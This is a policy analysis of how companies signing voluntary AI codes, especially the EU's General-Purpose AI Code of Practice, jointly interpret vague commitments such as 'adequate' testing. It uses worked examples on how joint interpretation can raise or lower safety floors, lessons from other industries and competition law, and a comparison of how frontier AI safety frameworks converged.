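# How signatories of voluntary AI codes jointly shape what compliance means

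## What a voluntary AI code is and who decides what it requires

A voluntary AI code is a written set of commitments that companies choose to sign, covering how they build, test and release AI models. Some codes rely only on the signatories keeping their word, while others are backed by a law. For example, a company that follows the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, can use this to show that it meets the EU's AI Act. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Voluntary codes use general terms, so somebody has to decide what those terms require in practice. Signatories often do this together, in a standing body that can be called a signatory forum.

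Measure 3.5 of the GPAI Code's Safety and Security chapter shows why someone has to decide what a code requires. After releasing one of the most advanced models, a company must let outsiders keep testing it by providing "an adequate number of independent external evaluators with adequate free access". The non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces the measure in its web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Evaluators must get the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out) if it has one, and the version with the fewest safeguards. But the measure does not specify how many evaluators there must be, how long they may test or how many queries they may run. The number of evaluators may also differ between these kinds of access, and each company publishes its own criteria for choosing among applicants.

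One company might give two university groups a month of access, while another might give fifteen organisations an open account for as long as the model is on sale. Both could claim to comply, and nothing in the measure itself would prove either of them wrong.

Elsewhere, the drafters set specific time limits. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's involvement, and it cannot normally hold back an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days. These rules need little interpretation. The code is less definite about how much time evaluators need before a release, giving at least 20 business days only as an example of what is "appropriate for most systemic risks". On the most important question, whether a model is safe enough to release, each signatory defines its own risk tiers, describes how it will use them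 and justifies the result.

The glossary gives weight to the companies' shared opinion. Signatories must take "appropriate" measures, and a measure can be appropriate because it follows best practice. Best practice is whatever is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. (Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.) So if the leading companies come to accept two evaluators as good practice, their acceptance is some evidence that two is enough. The chapter limits this influence, though how well it does so depends on who interprets the commitments. In its recitals, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, which the glossary places beyond best practice. They also recognise that they must read the commitments in light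 of the aim of reducing systemic risk, and in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

### Writing, interpreting and enforcing

One group of people writes the GPAI Code, another interprets it and a third enforces it.

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write the code, and nine of them are credited on its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The process was unusually open for technical rule-making. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting, including model developers, firms that build on their models, civil society groups and academics, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024). Three public drafts followed, each open to comment.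 Over 1,000 stakeholders gave input in total, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The final text came out more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May 2025.

Each company first interprets the code internally, because its staff must turn "adequate" into a number before they can act. Since 30 January 2026, the companies have also interpreted it jointly in a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the taskforce's purpose as "a coherent application of the Code". Only signatories are members, so the academics and civil society groups who commented on the drafts have no seats. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reported that the taskforce discussed post-market monitoring, the subject of Measure 3.5, at its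 fourth meeting on 17 July 2026.

Article 56 of the AI Act sets out who may help draw up a code of practice. The AI Office may invite developers and national authorities to take part, while civil society, academia and independent experts "may support the process". The article has no equivalent rules on who may help interpret a code once it exists. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter seem to have had the AI Office in mind for this role. In a statement issued with the chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reprints, they asked the Office to give continuing guidance on how to comply and to involve independent experts in regular reviews of the text. They also doubted that the Office had enough staff for its work. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. An understaffed regulator has good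 reason to ask companies what is feasible, and some reason to accept their answers.

The AI Office enforces the Act. It gained its powers over new models on 2 August 2026, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A signatory that falls short of a commitment in the Code has not necessarily broken the law, but it has lost its evidence of complying with it. Breaches of the Act's duties on general-purpose models can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL notes.

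### The law behind the GPAI Code

Two articles of the Act contain the duties, and companies can use the Code to show that they have met them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. Article 53 requires all developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The drafters of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would ever come under Article 55, and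 they warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the threshold.

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter offers a standard form for documenting a model. The Copyright chapter covers matters such as which websites a company's data-collecting software may copy and how rights holders can complain. Both relate to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter relates to Article 55 and is by far the longest, with ten commitments. It centres on a safety framework, which is a company's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Before each release, the company also sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable.

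A code has this role only if the authorities find it adequate. On 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply, the Commission published its opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board, which represents the member states, reached the same view. If they had found the Code inadequate, the Commission could have imposed common rules of its own, which gave developers a reason to take part in the drafting.

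Even so, following the Code protects a company less than complying with a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that the official standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that complies with such a standard is presumed to obey the law, but the Code confers no such presumption. Samwald and colleagues write in the opening objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office can therefore conclude that a company has breached Article 55 even if, on the company's own reading, it has kept every commitment.

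Signatories mostly gain lighter supervision. The Commission promises to concentrate on whether they follow the Code, and the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) presents this as more predictable and less of an administrative burden. The Commission may also count adherence in a company's favour when it sets a fine. It said that, at the start, it would treat signatories that had not yet put every commitment into effect as acting in good faith. Lawyers call this kind of arrangement a safe harbour, meaning legal protection or lighter supervision for a company that follows an agreed standard. The GPAI Code is a partial safe harbour because it offers lighter supervision but not immunity.

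The European Commission's page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign but remains subject to the Act, and it has to satisfy the AI Office by what Articles 53 and 55 call "alternative adequate means". According to the Commission's published answers on signing, a non-signatory reports the measures it has taken and explains how they meet its duties, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's measures. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office knows less about how the company works.

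Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. This choice is odd because the Act expressly provides for the reverse, allowing a developer without systemic-risk models to limit itself to the Article 53 part of a code. The Commission still accepted xAI's signature. In practice, a company can therefore sign only the chapters it likes, but it loses the benefits of the ones it leaves out.

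### Why interpretation matters more when a law refers to the code

Suppose a signatory interprets "adequate number" in a code as two. If no law backs the code, critics may complain and customers may notice, but the interpretation has no legal consequences and other companies can ignore it. If a law does back the code, the interpretation helps determine whether the company has met a legal duty, how closely the regulator watches it and possibly how large a fine it pays.

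The way signatories and the AI Office interpret the Code can also affect companies that never signed. If Meta compares its own measures with those in the Code, it has to interpret what the Code requires, and the most readily available interpretation is the one that the signatories and the AI Office have worked out together. Until this year the Commission had a stronger instrument, the power to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the Union, although the Act never defined what that would mean for non-signatories. An amending regulation removed this power; it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Code now affects non-signatories mainly indirectly, through comparison with their own measures.

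The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, and signatories must sign any new version separately. AI models change much faster than that, so between reviews the practical way to keep the Code up to date is to reinterpret its existing text, which needs no new signatures.

Interpretation arguably matters most where there is no law, because companies then have the last word. Under the GPAI Code they do not, since the AI Office can issue guidance, reject a lax reading and, since August, act on its view. This is probably the best reason to hope that the EU's arrangement will work better than one run by companies alone, but it is a weaker safeguard than it looks. An agency will find it awkward to punish a company for following a reading that took shape in discussions the agency chaired. Signatories may also withdraw at any time, which gives the Office some reason not to press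 them too hard, even though a company that leaves must then show compliance in the more laborious way that Meta does.

### The floor and the lowest common denominator

The floor is the lowest level of safety practice found among the companies a code covers. It can differ from the minimum set in the code's text. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter sets a minimum that "goes far beyond current industry practices". If CSET is right, the floor will rise, provided the companies read the chapter the same way.

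Suppose, in the evaluator example, that five signatories bring in 1, 2, 6, 10 and 12 evaluators, so the floor is 1. They meet to agree on what "adequate" means. If they settle on 4 and keep to it, two companies must do more and the floor rises to 4. If the company with one evaluator refuses to accept anything higher, and the others give way for the sake of agreement, the shared reading becomes 1. This is a lowest common denominator, a shared standard set at what the least willing member accepts. The floor has not moved, but the company with twelve evaluators now knows that it could drop eleven of them and still comply. A forum can therefore do harm even if no company's practice falls below the existing floor.

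The eight cases that follow help assess which of these outcomes signatory forums tend to produce, and under what conditions. Three concern AI: the companies' own safety frameworks, the EU taskforce, and the White House accord and other pledges of 2026. These are recent, and few of their results have been measured. The other five come from online disinformation, chemicals, finance, advertising and nuclear power, where companies have been interpreting their own codes for longer and, in most cases, the results have been measured.

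## How joint interpretation can raise or lower a standard

A signatory forum's effect on safety depends on how its members agree on a reading of the code and on what the more careful members do afterwards. Suppose five companies have signed a code that requires "adequate" testing before they release a model. If each decided alone, they would test for 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 hours, so the minimum is 50 hours and the mean is 310.

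### Five companies and the word "adequate"

Suppose the forum sets a minimum by majority vote. Three companies already test for at least 200 hours, so a minimum of 200 can pass, while 400 would get only two votes. The two companies that test least must then increase to 200 hours. If the others don't change, the shortest testing time rises to 200 hours and the mean rises to 360.

The same vote can have a worse result. Managers at the 800-hour company now know that their competitors, and possibly the regulator, regard 200 hours as adequate. Their other 600 hours cost money, delay releases and bring no extra legal protection. If they and the 400-hour company cut back to 200, the minimum stays at 200 but the average falls to 200 as well, and the industry as a whole tests much less than before the forum met.

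If the forum needs unanimity, the 50-hour company can veto every higher number, and the shared reading is the lowest common denominator, 50.

If a regulator rejects any reading below 150 hours, the 50-hour company can still veto 200, but the lowest reading it can hold out for is 150. The regulator doesn't change the result of a majority vote, because 200 already passes. It also does nothing to keep the careful companies at their current hours.

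| Shared reading | Response of the more careful companies | Hours at the five companies | Floor | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 | 50 | 310 |
| 200, by majority | Carry on | 200, 200, 200, 400, 800 | 200 | 360 |
| 200, by majority | Drop to it | 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 50, by unanimity | Carry on | 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 | 50 | 310 |
| 50, by unanimity | Drop to it | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 50 |
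| 150, by unanimity with a regulator | Carry on | 150, 150, 200, 400, 800 | 150 | 340 |
| 150, by unanimity with a regulator | Drop to it | 150, 150, 150, 150, 150 | 150 | 150 |

In the third row, the forum has both raised the floor and lowered the best practice. Whether that is an improvement depends on where the harm comes from. Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) describes an island whose residents each build a stretch of sea wall, so the lowest stretch determines how well everyone is protected. Misuse of AI is often like this. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so better safeguards on other models do little to help. Other dangers depend on the most advanced company. If a model is the first that can do something very dangerous, safety depends on how well its own developer tested it.

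Suppose every 100 hours of testing has an even chance of finding a dangerous flaw that is still there. Then 50 hours of testing will miss the flaw 71% of the time, 200 hours 25% of the time, and 800 hours 0.4% of the time. When 200 hours becomes the norm, a criminal's chance of finding the flaw in the least tested model falls from 71% to 25%. But if the company that tested for 800 hours is the most advanced and cuts back to the norm, the chance of missing the flaw in the most dangerous model rises from 0.4% to 25%, which is 64 times as high. If the most advanced company tested for only 50 hours, raising the floor reduces both dangers.

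### What pushes a shared reading up

Companies have a selfish reason to care how their rivals behave. Outsiders often cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, so an accident at one damages the reputation of all. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites earlier work which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more on the stock market than the company making the recall. The paper treats an industry's reputation as a shared resource that any one company can spoil for the rest.

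They tested the idea on 735 firms with chemical operations in the United States, using 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone. For each accident, they measured how the other firms' shares moved over the following five days, relative to what would be expected from the overall market. Before December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. After Bhopal the loss was about 1.1%. It became negligible once the American chemical industry started its own safety programme, Responsible Care.

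This is good evidence that companies share a reputation and that a joint programme can protect it, but much weaker evidence that the programme made anyone safer. Barnett and King could not observe why investors had calmed down. Their best guess is that members had become better at communicating, through plant tours and by explaining risks to local officials, and they point out that earlier studies had not found members improving faster than non-members. To protect its industry's name, a company has to reassure people, and becoming safer is only one way to do that, often an expensive one.

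Companies can also exchange methods. The 50-hour company may stop at 50 because its staff do not know how to use more time. If the 800-hour company shares its tests, each hour of testing finds more, and the 50-hour company may improve. This exchange is less vulnerable to a veto than bargaining over a number, because it does not require a vote. The chemical trade press reported that large firms helped small ones in this way under Responsible Care. AI companies have reasons not to share their tests, though, because a good test can reveal how a model was built or how to misuse it.

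Peer pressure is harder to rely on. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that fishing and farming communities could look after shared resources without a government forcing them to, when members were able to negotiate, watch each other and enforce the rules. A forum makes negotiation easy. Watching is harder because a company can see its rivals' published reports but not inside their laboratories. Enforcement is usually the weakest part. Under Responsible Care, members mostly reported on their own compliance, and punishments were mild or absent, partly because the association feared competition law and wanted to keep its members.

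The prospect of a law gives companies a stronger motive to act voluntarily. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models why companies volunteer when they expect regulation. Campaigning for a law costs consumers time and money, so they will do it only if the law would be much better than what companies already offer. Suppose a strict law would be worth 100 to consumers and getting it passed would cost them 30. If the threat of that law leads companies to voluntarily do something worth 71, campaigning is no longer worthwhile, because it would leave consumers with only 70.

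The data on toxic chemicals fit the model. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their toxic releases when that threat grew. The measure is indirect, since people who join conservation groups may also influence companies as customers, employees or neighbours. Still, the finding is evidence that pollution fell, not only that firms' reputations improved.

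### What pushes it down

The same model explains why voluntary action can be disappointing. In the example, consumers get 71 when the law would have given them 100. If campaigning costs 90 instead of 30, the companies need to offer only a little over 10. So when the public finds it difficult to organise, companies can avoid a law by offering very little. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone better off, once the costs of influencing policy are included. Consumers can be better off because they save the cost of a campaign, even though the chemical plants are dirtier than the law would have allowed. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), the economist Thomas Lyon admitted that the sudden popularity of voluntary environmental protection could look "strange, if not downright suspicious".

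Free riding makes companies do too little even when they all want the same result. Suppose an extra 100 hours of testing costs a company 30 and prevents 100 in damage to the industry's reputation, spread evenly over five companies. The company gets back only 20, so it does not do the extra testing. If all five do it, each pays 30 and gets back 100. This is the best argument for a shared reading of the code, because each company does better when all are bound than when none are. But each would do best if the other four tested and it did not, so somebody needs to check that they keep the agreement.

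Barnett and King found that chemical firms outside Responsible Care gained as much protection from it as members did, and could not fully explain why firms joined. One suggestion is that chemical companies buy from each other, so large ones can press their suppliers to join.

Adverse selection is the tendency of poor performers to join a scheme to share its good reputation. A company with a bad record gains more from a badge than one that is already trusted. Barnett and King argue that for a scheme to single out good performers, joining must be too burdensome for bad ones but worthwhile for good ones. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms. A lenient reading of the rules makes joining easy. Researchers have measured this in the chemical industry, as the section on Responsible Care describes.

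Adverse selection has a further effect in a signatory forum because new members vote. If three more companies join the original five, each content with 50 hours, a majority requires five of eight votes. Only four companies test for 100 hours or more, so even a minimum of 100 fails. The majority reading falls from 200 hours to 50, although none of the original companies has changed its position. Adding signatories, which a code's sponsors usually announce as a success, can therefore weaken the code's requirements.

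Unanimity does the same damage more directly. Forums tend towards it even when their rules allow a vote, because signing is voluntary and a company that loses the vote can leave. In practice, the 50-hour company has a veto whenever the others would rather keep it in than insist on 200 hours. The veto is weaker when leaving would be worse for the company. A company that leaves the GPAI Code faces the same extra work as Meta, so its threat to leave is less convincing than it would be if the Code weren't backed by law.

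### When the companies' reading becomes the official one

A regulator's idea of what standard is too low may itself come from the companies it regulates. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of a law comes partly from the organisations that are supposed to obey it. In her account, when a law is vague, managers and lawyers inside companies have to decide what obeying it looks like. They tend to choose procedures that resemble legal ones and do not interfere much with the business. Companies copy each other, and consultants recommend what has become common. Judges and regulators need some way to tell whether a company has made a proper effort, so they begin to treat the common procedure as a sign that it has, which lets companies comply by doing what they had already chosen to do.

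Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger studied one case of this in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), which examines the internal grievance procedures that American employers set up for discrimination complaints. Civil rights law did not require these procedures. Edelman and her colleagues looked at advice in personnel journals, the spread of the procedures among employers, and federal court decisions. The journals told employers that a grievance procedure would protect them in court when judges had given little reason to think so. Employers set up the procedures, and the courts gradually came to give them weight. In 1998 the Supreme Court made a complaints procedure part of a formal defence for employers in some harassment cases.

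The order of events fits the theory well, since professionals promised the legal protection before it existed. This does not prove that judges were simply deferring to employers, because judges may also have thought, perhaps correctly, that a good grievance procedure helps victims. The study also covers only one area of law in one country. The theory is worrying because a court can check that a procedure exists much more easily than it can check that it works.

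AI codes carry a similar risk. If a forum settles on 200 hours of testing, an official who visits a company will naturally ask whether it did its 200 hours, and may never get to the harder question of whether 200 hours is enough to find the danger. The GPAI Code makes this somewhat more likely, because its glossary defines best practice partly by what developers accept among themselves.

Julia Black, a British legal scholar, sees shared interpretation much more favourably. In *Rules and Regulators* (1997) and *Regulatory Conversations* (2002) she argued that rules always need interpreting, because rule-makers cannot foresee every case. Adding detail does not solve this, since detailed rules also have gaps and encourage people to look for them. A rule is certain only when the people who use it understand its words and purpose in roughly the same way, and they reach that understanding by talking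 to each other. On this view, a regulator that refused to discuss what "adequate" means with the companies would get 21 different readings rather than a purer one.

Black is surely right that companies must be involved, since they know most about their own models. But her argument does not require companies to interpret a code alone, and Edelman's evidence is a reason for them not to. The two accounts differ mostly on how much to trust a discussion in which companies have most of the knowledge and most of the seats. Edelman's followers would worry less about a forum if independent experts took part and someone regularly compared the agreed interpretation with what later went wrong.

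Some evidence on when companies keep such promises comes from air pollution regulation. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduced penalties for facilities that found and reported their own violations. Because the promise was easy to make, the paper examined which facilities acted on it.

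Facilities were more likely to follow through when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". Facilities chose whether to take part, so some of the difference may come from the kind of manager who volunteers.

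These results conflict somewhat with those of Maxwell and colleagues, who found that the threat of regulation made companies cleaner. But the threats were of different kinds. A general expectation of new laws affects a whole industry, while an explicit threat to one facility may lead its managers to make a promise only to get rid of the inspector. Close and regular supervision seems to work better than a single warning. In the example of the five companies, this unfortunately implies that the 50-hour company, whose behaviour the forum most needs to change, is also the one whose signature is worth least.

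### What competition law allows

Signatories who meet in a forum are also competitors, so competition law limits what they may do there. The best-known American case about the interpretation of a voluntary safety code is the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). The Society, a non-profit with over 90,000 members, publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. The code required each boiler to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 its rival Hydrolevel, whose device worked with a short time delay, won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

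John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and James and Hardin helped to draft a letter asking the Society whether a device with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer. The Society's staff passed the letter to Hardin in the usual way, and Hardin wrote the reply. He treated it as "unofficial" so that he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. A full-time employee signed the reply without checking it, and it went out on the Society's letterhead.

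The reply said that a time delay gave no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This was wrong, because a device fitted high enough could wait and still cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972 the Society wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers remained wary. The Society later investigated and cleared its officials without discovering James's part in the letter. Hydrolevel eventually sold everything it owned, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

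The Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that the Society was liable, even though the men had acted for their own companies. Customers had believed the letter because of the Society's reputation, and only the Society could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse. The majority rejected the Society's argument that it should be liable only if it had approved what its officials did, because that rule would reward an organisation for knowing as little as possible. After a retrial on damages, the parties settled for $4.75 million.

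The dissenting judges reasonably worried that an organisation in the Society's position might stop interpreting its own code. The Society answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and one dishonest answer had exposed it to damages that might have crippled it. The majority left some room for honest interpretation, noting that nobody had challenged "a good-faith interpretation" of a code that health or safety considerations reasonably supported.

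Hardin's reading was too strict, the opposite of the danger in the worked example. Companies can use interpretation to excuse themselves, but a strong company can also use it to shut out a rival, for instance by reading "adequate" to mean a test that only it can perform. The same precautions help against both. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), a commentary by the American Society of Civil Engineers, recommends committees with an equal balance of interests whose members disclose what they stand to gain. A regulator chairs the EU's Signatory Taskforce, so no competitor can do quite what Hardin did. However, the taskforce lacks a balance of interests because all its other members are developers.

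American courts now judge most joint standards by weighing their harm to competition against their benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense from engineers who had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices led to dangerous buildings. Ten years later, in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head*, it upheld liability against a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring. The company had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with recruits to vote down plastic pipes. In 2004 Congress gave some protection to standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, including relief from triple damages if they notify the authorities. The protection does not cover the companies that take part, and a forum of developers alone would probably not qualify. The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their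 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, unless they bring benefits that outweigh the harm and that consumers share. Encouragement from a public authority does not lift the ban, so having the AI Office as chair is not a defence in itself. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a joint standard is normally safe if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can get access to the standard on fair terms. For sustainability standards, the guidelines let participants bind themselves, provided that each remains free to do more than the standard requires. That principle fits AI safety well, though it is unclear whether AI safety counts as sustainability.

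Under both systems, the five companies could probably agree on a minimum of 200 hours, share their test methods and publish the result. They would be in serious legal trouble if they agreed not to test for more than 200 hours. German carmakers made a very similar agreement. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. The US Justice Department brought a comparable case against American carmakers in 1969 and settled it.

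Some agreements that would raise safety are also risky under competition law. Competitors who jointly delay a release restrict what customers can buy and would need a strong justification. A joint refusal to deal with a company that ignores the code could look like a boycott. These limits make it harder for a forum to discipline the 50-hour company. Competition law also doesn't prevent the worst outcome in the majority example, because it applies to agreements and other forms of coordination. The 800-hour company does nothing unlawful if it hears that 200 hours is enough and decides on its own to cut back.

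## How AI companies' own safety frameworks came to resemble each other

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, before any law required them to. Each company wrote its own, with no common text to interpret and no signatory forum, but the frameworks came to resemble each other. Companies borrowed from rivals and from the same few outside experts, and two governments persuaded many of them to promise to publish the same kind of document. Lawmakers in California and the drafters of the GPAI Code then built on the idea of a safety framework.

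### The first frameworks

Most frameworks rest on an if-then commitment. If tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping amateurs make a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, with detailed requirements for levels 2 and 3 and very little for the higher ones, which the company hoped to fill in later. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

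Looking back on the first two and a half years of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped for a "race to the top" in which rivals would adopt similar policies. It counted the OpenAI and DeepMind frameworks as a success because both companies had acted "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and DeepMind eight. The dates fit imitation, but METR published a primer on such frameworks in the same period, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. The documents themselves contain better evidence of borrowing. In a footnote to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind refers readers to METR's comparison of such frameworks, Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, a British government paper and reports by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

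Each company also interprets and amends its own framework. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk minimal and extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one had pushed staff to test often rather than well. That may be right, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapse, but Anthropic itself decided how much the missed deadline mattered and what the new one should be.

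### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, four days after DeepMind's release, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) gave them until the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and to explain how it would stay below them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

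The code was voluntary and had no law behind it. Each company decided for itself what "intolerable" meant, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". The code created no body to compare these definitions or settle disagreements. A company could change its approach later if it publicly explained why.

Four more companies signed afterwards. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six that had published none, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks separately, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. These eight signatories had missed the only dated promise in the commitments by about ten months, and the commitments contained no penalty for it. The leading American developers all kept the promise,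 though three of the 12 had started before the Seoul summit. The summit probably sped up work at companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, which published their first frameworks only after signing.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum was the closest thing these companies had to a signatory forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is an industry-supported non-profit whose tasks include identifying best practices, supporting standards and research, and helping companies share information with each other and with governments and academics. It has no code to enforce, but its technical reports provide some guidance on interpretation, because developers can learn what a reasonable test for dangerous abilities looks like by reading how members carry out theirs.

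Outsiders can read the finished reports but do not take part in the discussions behind them, so they cannot tell whether a recommendation reflects what the most careful member wanted or what the least careful one would accept. Some of this privacy is justified, because in 2025 the members signed an agreement to warn each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and publishing those warnings could help attackers. That reason hardly applies to a discussion of how many outside evaluators a company should hire.

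The Forum clearly has some influence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it, alongside governments and academics, among the bodies whose feedback may inform the company's risk assessments. It is harder to say how much influence the Forum has, because its members would have read each other's frameworks even without it.

### What converged and what did not

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three detailed frameworks that then existed, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The latest version (2025) covers 12 companies and records which of nine elements each framework contains. The first three companies' frameworks contain all nine. Comparing them with the frameworks of the companies that came later shows which elements spread.

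| Element | First three companies | Nine later companies | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Promise to update the framework | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Stated timing of tests | 3 | 6 | 9 |
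| Conditions for halting development | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Every later company copied the three elements that are easiest to promise, but fewer copied those that could delay a product or reveal an awkward result. Among the later companies, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have all nine elements, while Cohere has four. The six Forum members average 8.8 elements and the other six companies average 6. Membership may have helped, but the Forum's members are also among the richest developers, and three of them wrote the documents from which METR took its list.

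METR counted whether a framework included an element, not how strong the element was. A company that intends to explore outside oversight gets the same mark for accountability as one that has already arranged it, so the frameworks differ more than the table shows.

Companies agree most about which dangers to look for. Eleven of the 12 frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons in some form, and nearly all cover cyberattacks. Six cover AI that automates AI research. Companies differ on manipulation. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA cover it, while OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because persuasion did not meet the company's definition of severe harm.

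Anthropic and OpenAI set similar thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026 version) applies its threshold to models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version, still in use in August 2026) refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, defined as people with a basic relevant technical background.

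The frameworks use different baselines for judging how much a model helps an attacker. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that doesn't change when rivals release powerful models. Meta's first framework tested whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Under that test, a model counts as less dangerous as soon as another company sells one that can do the same. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in 2026, uses "substantially contribute", a test that covers more models.

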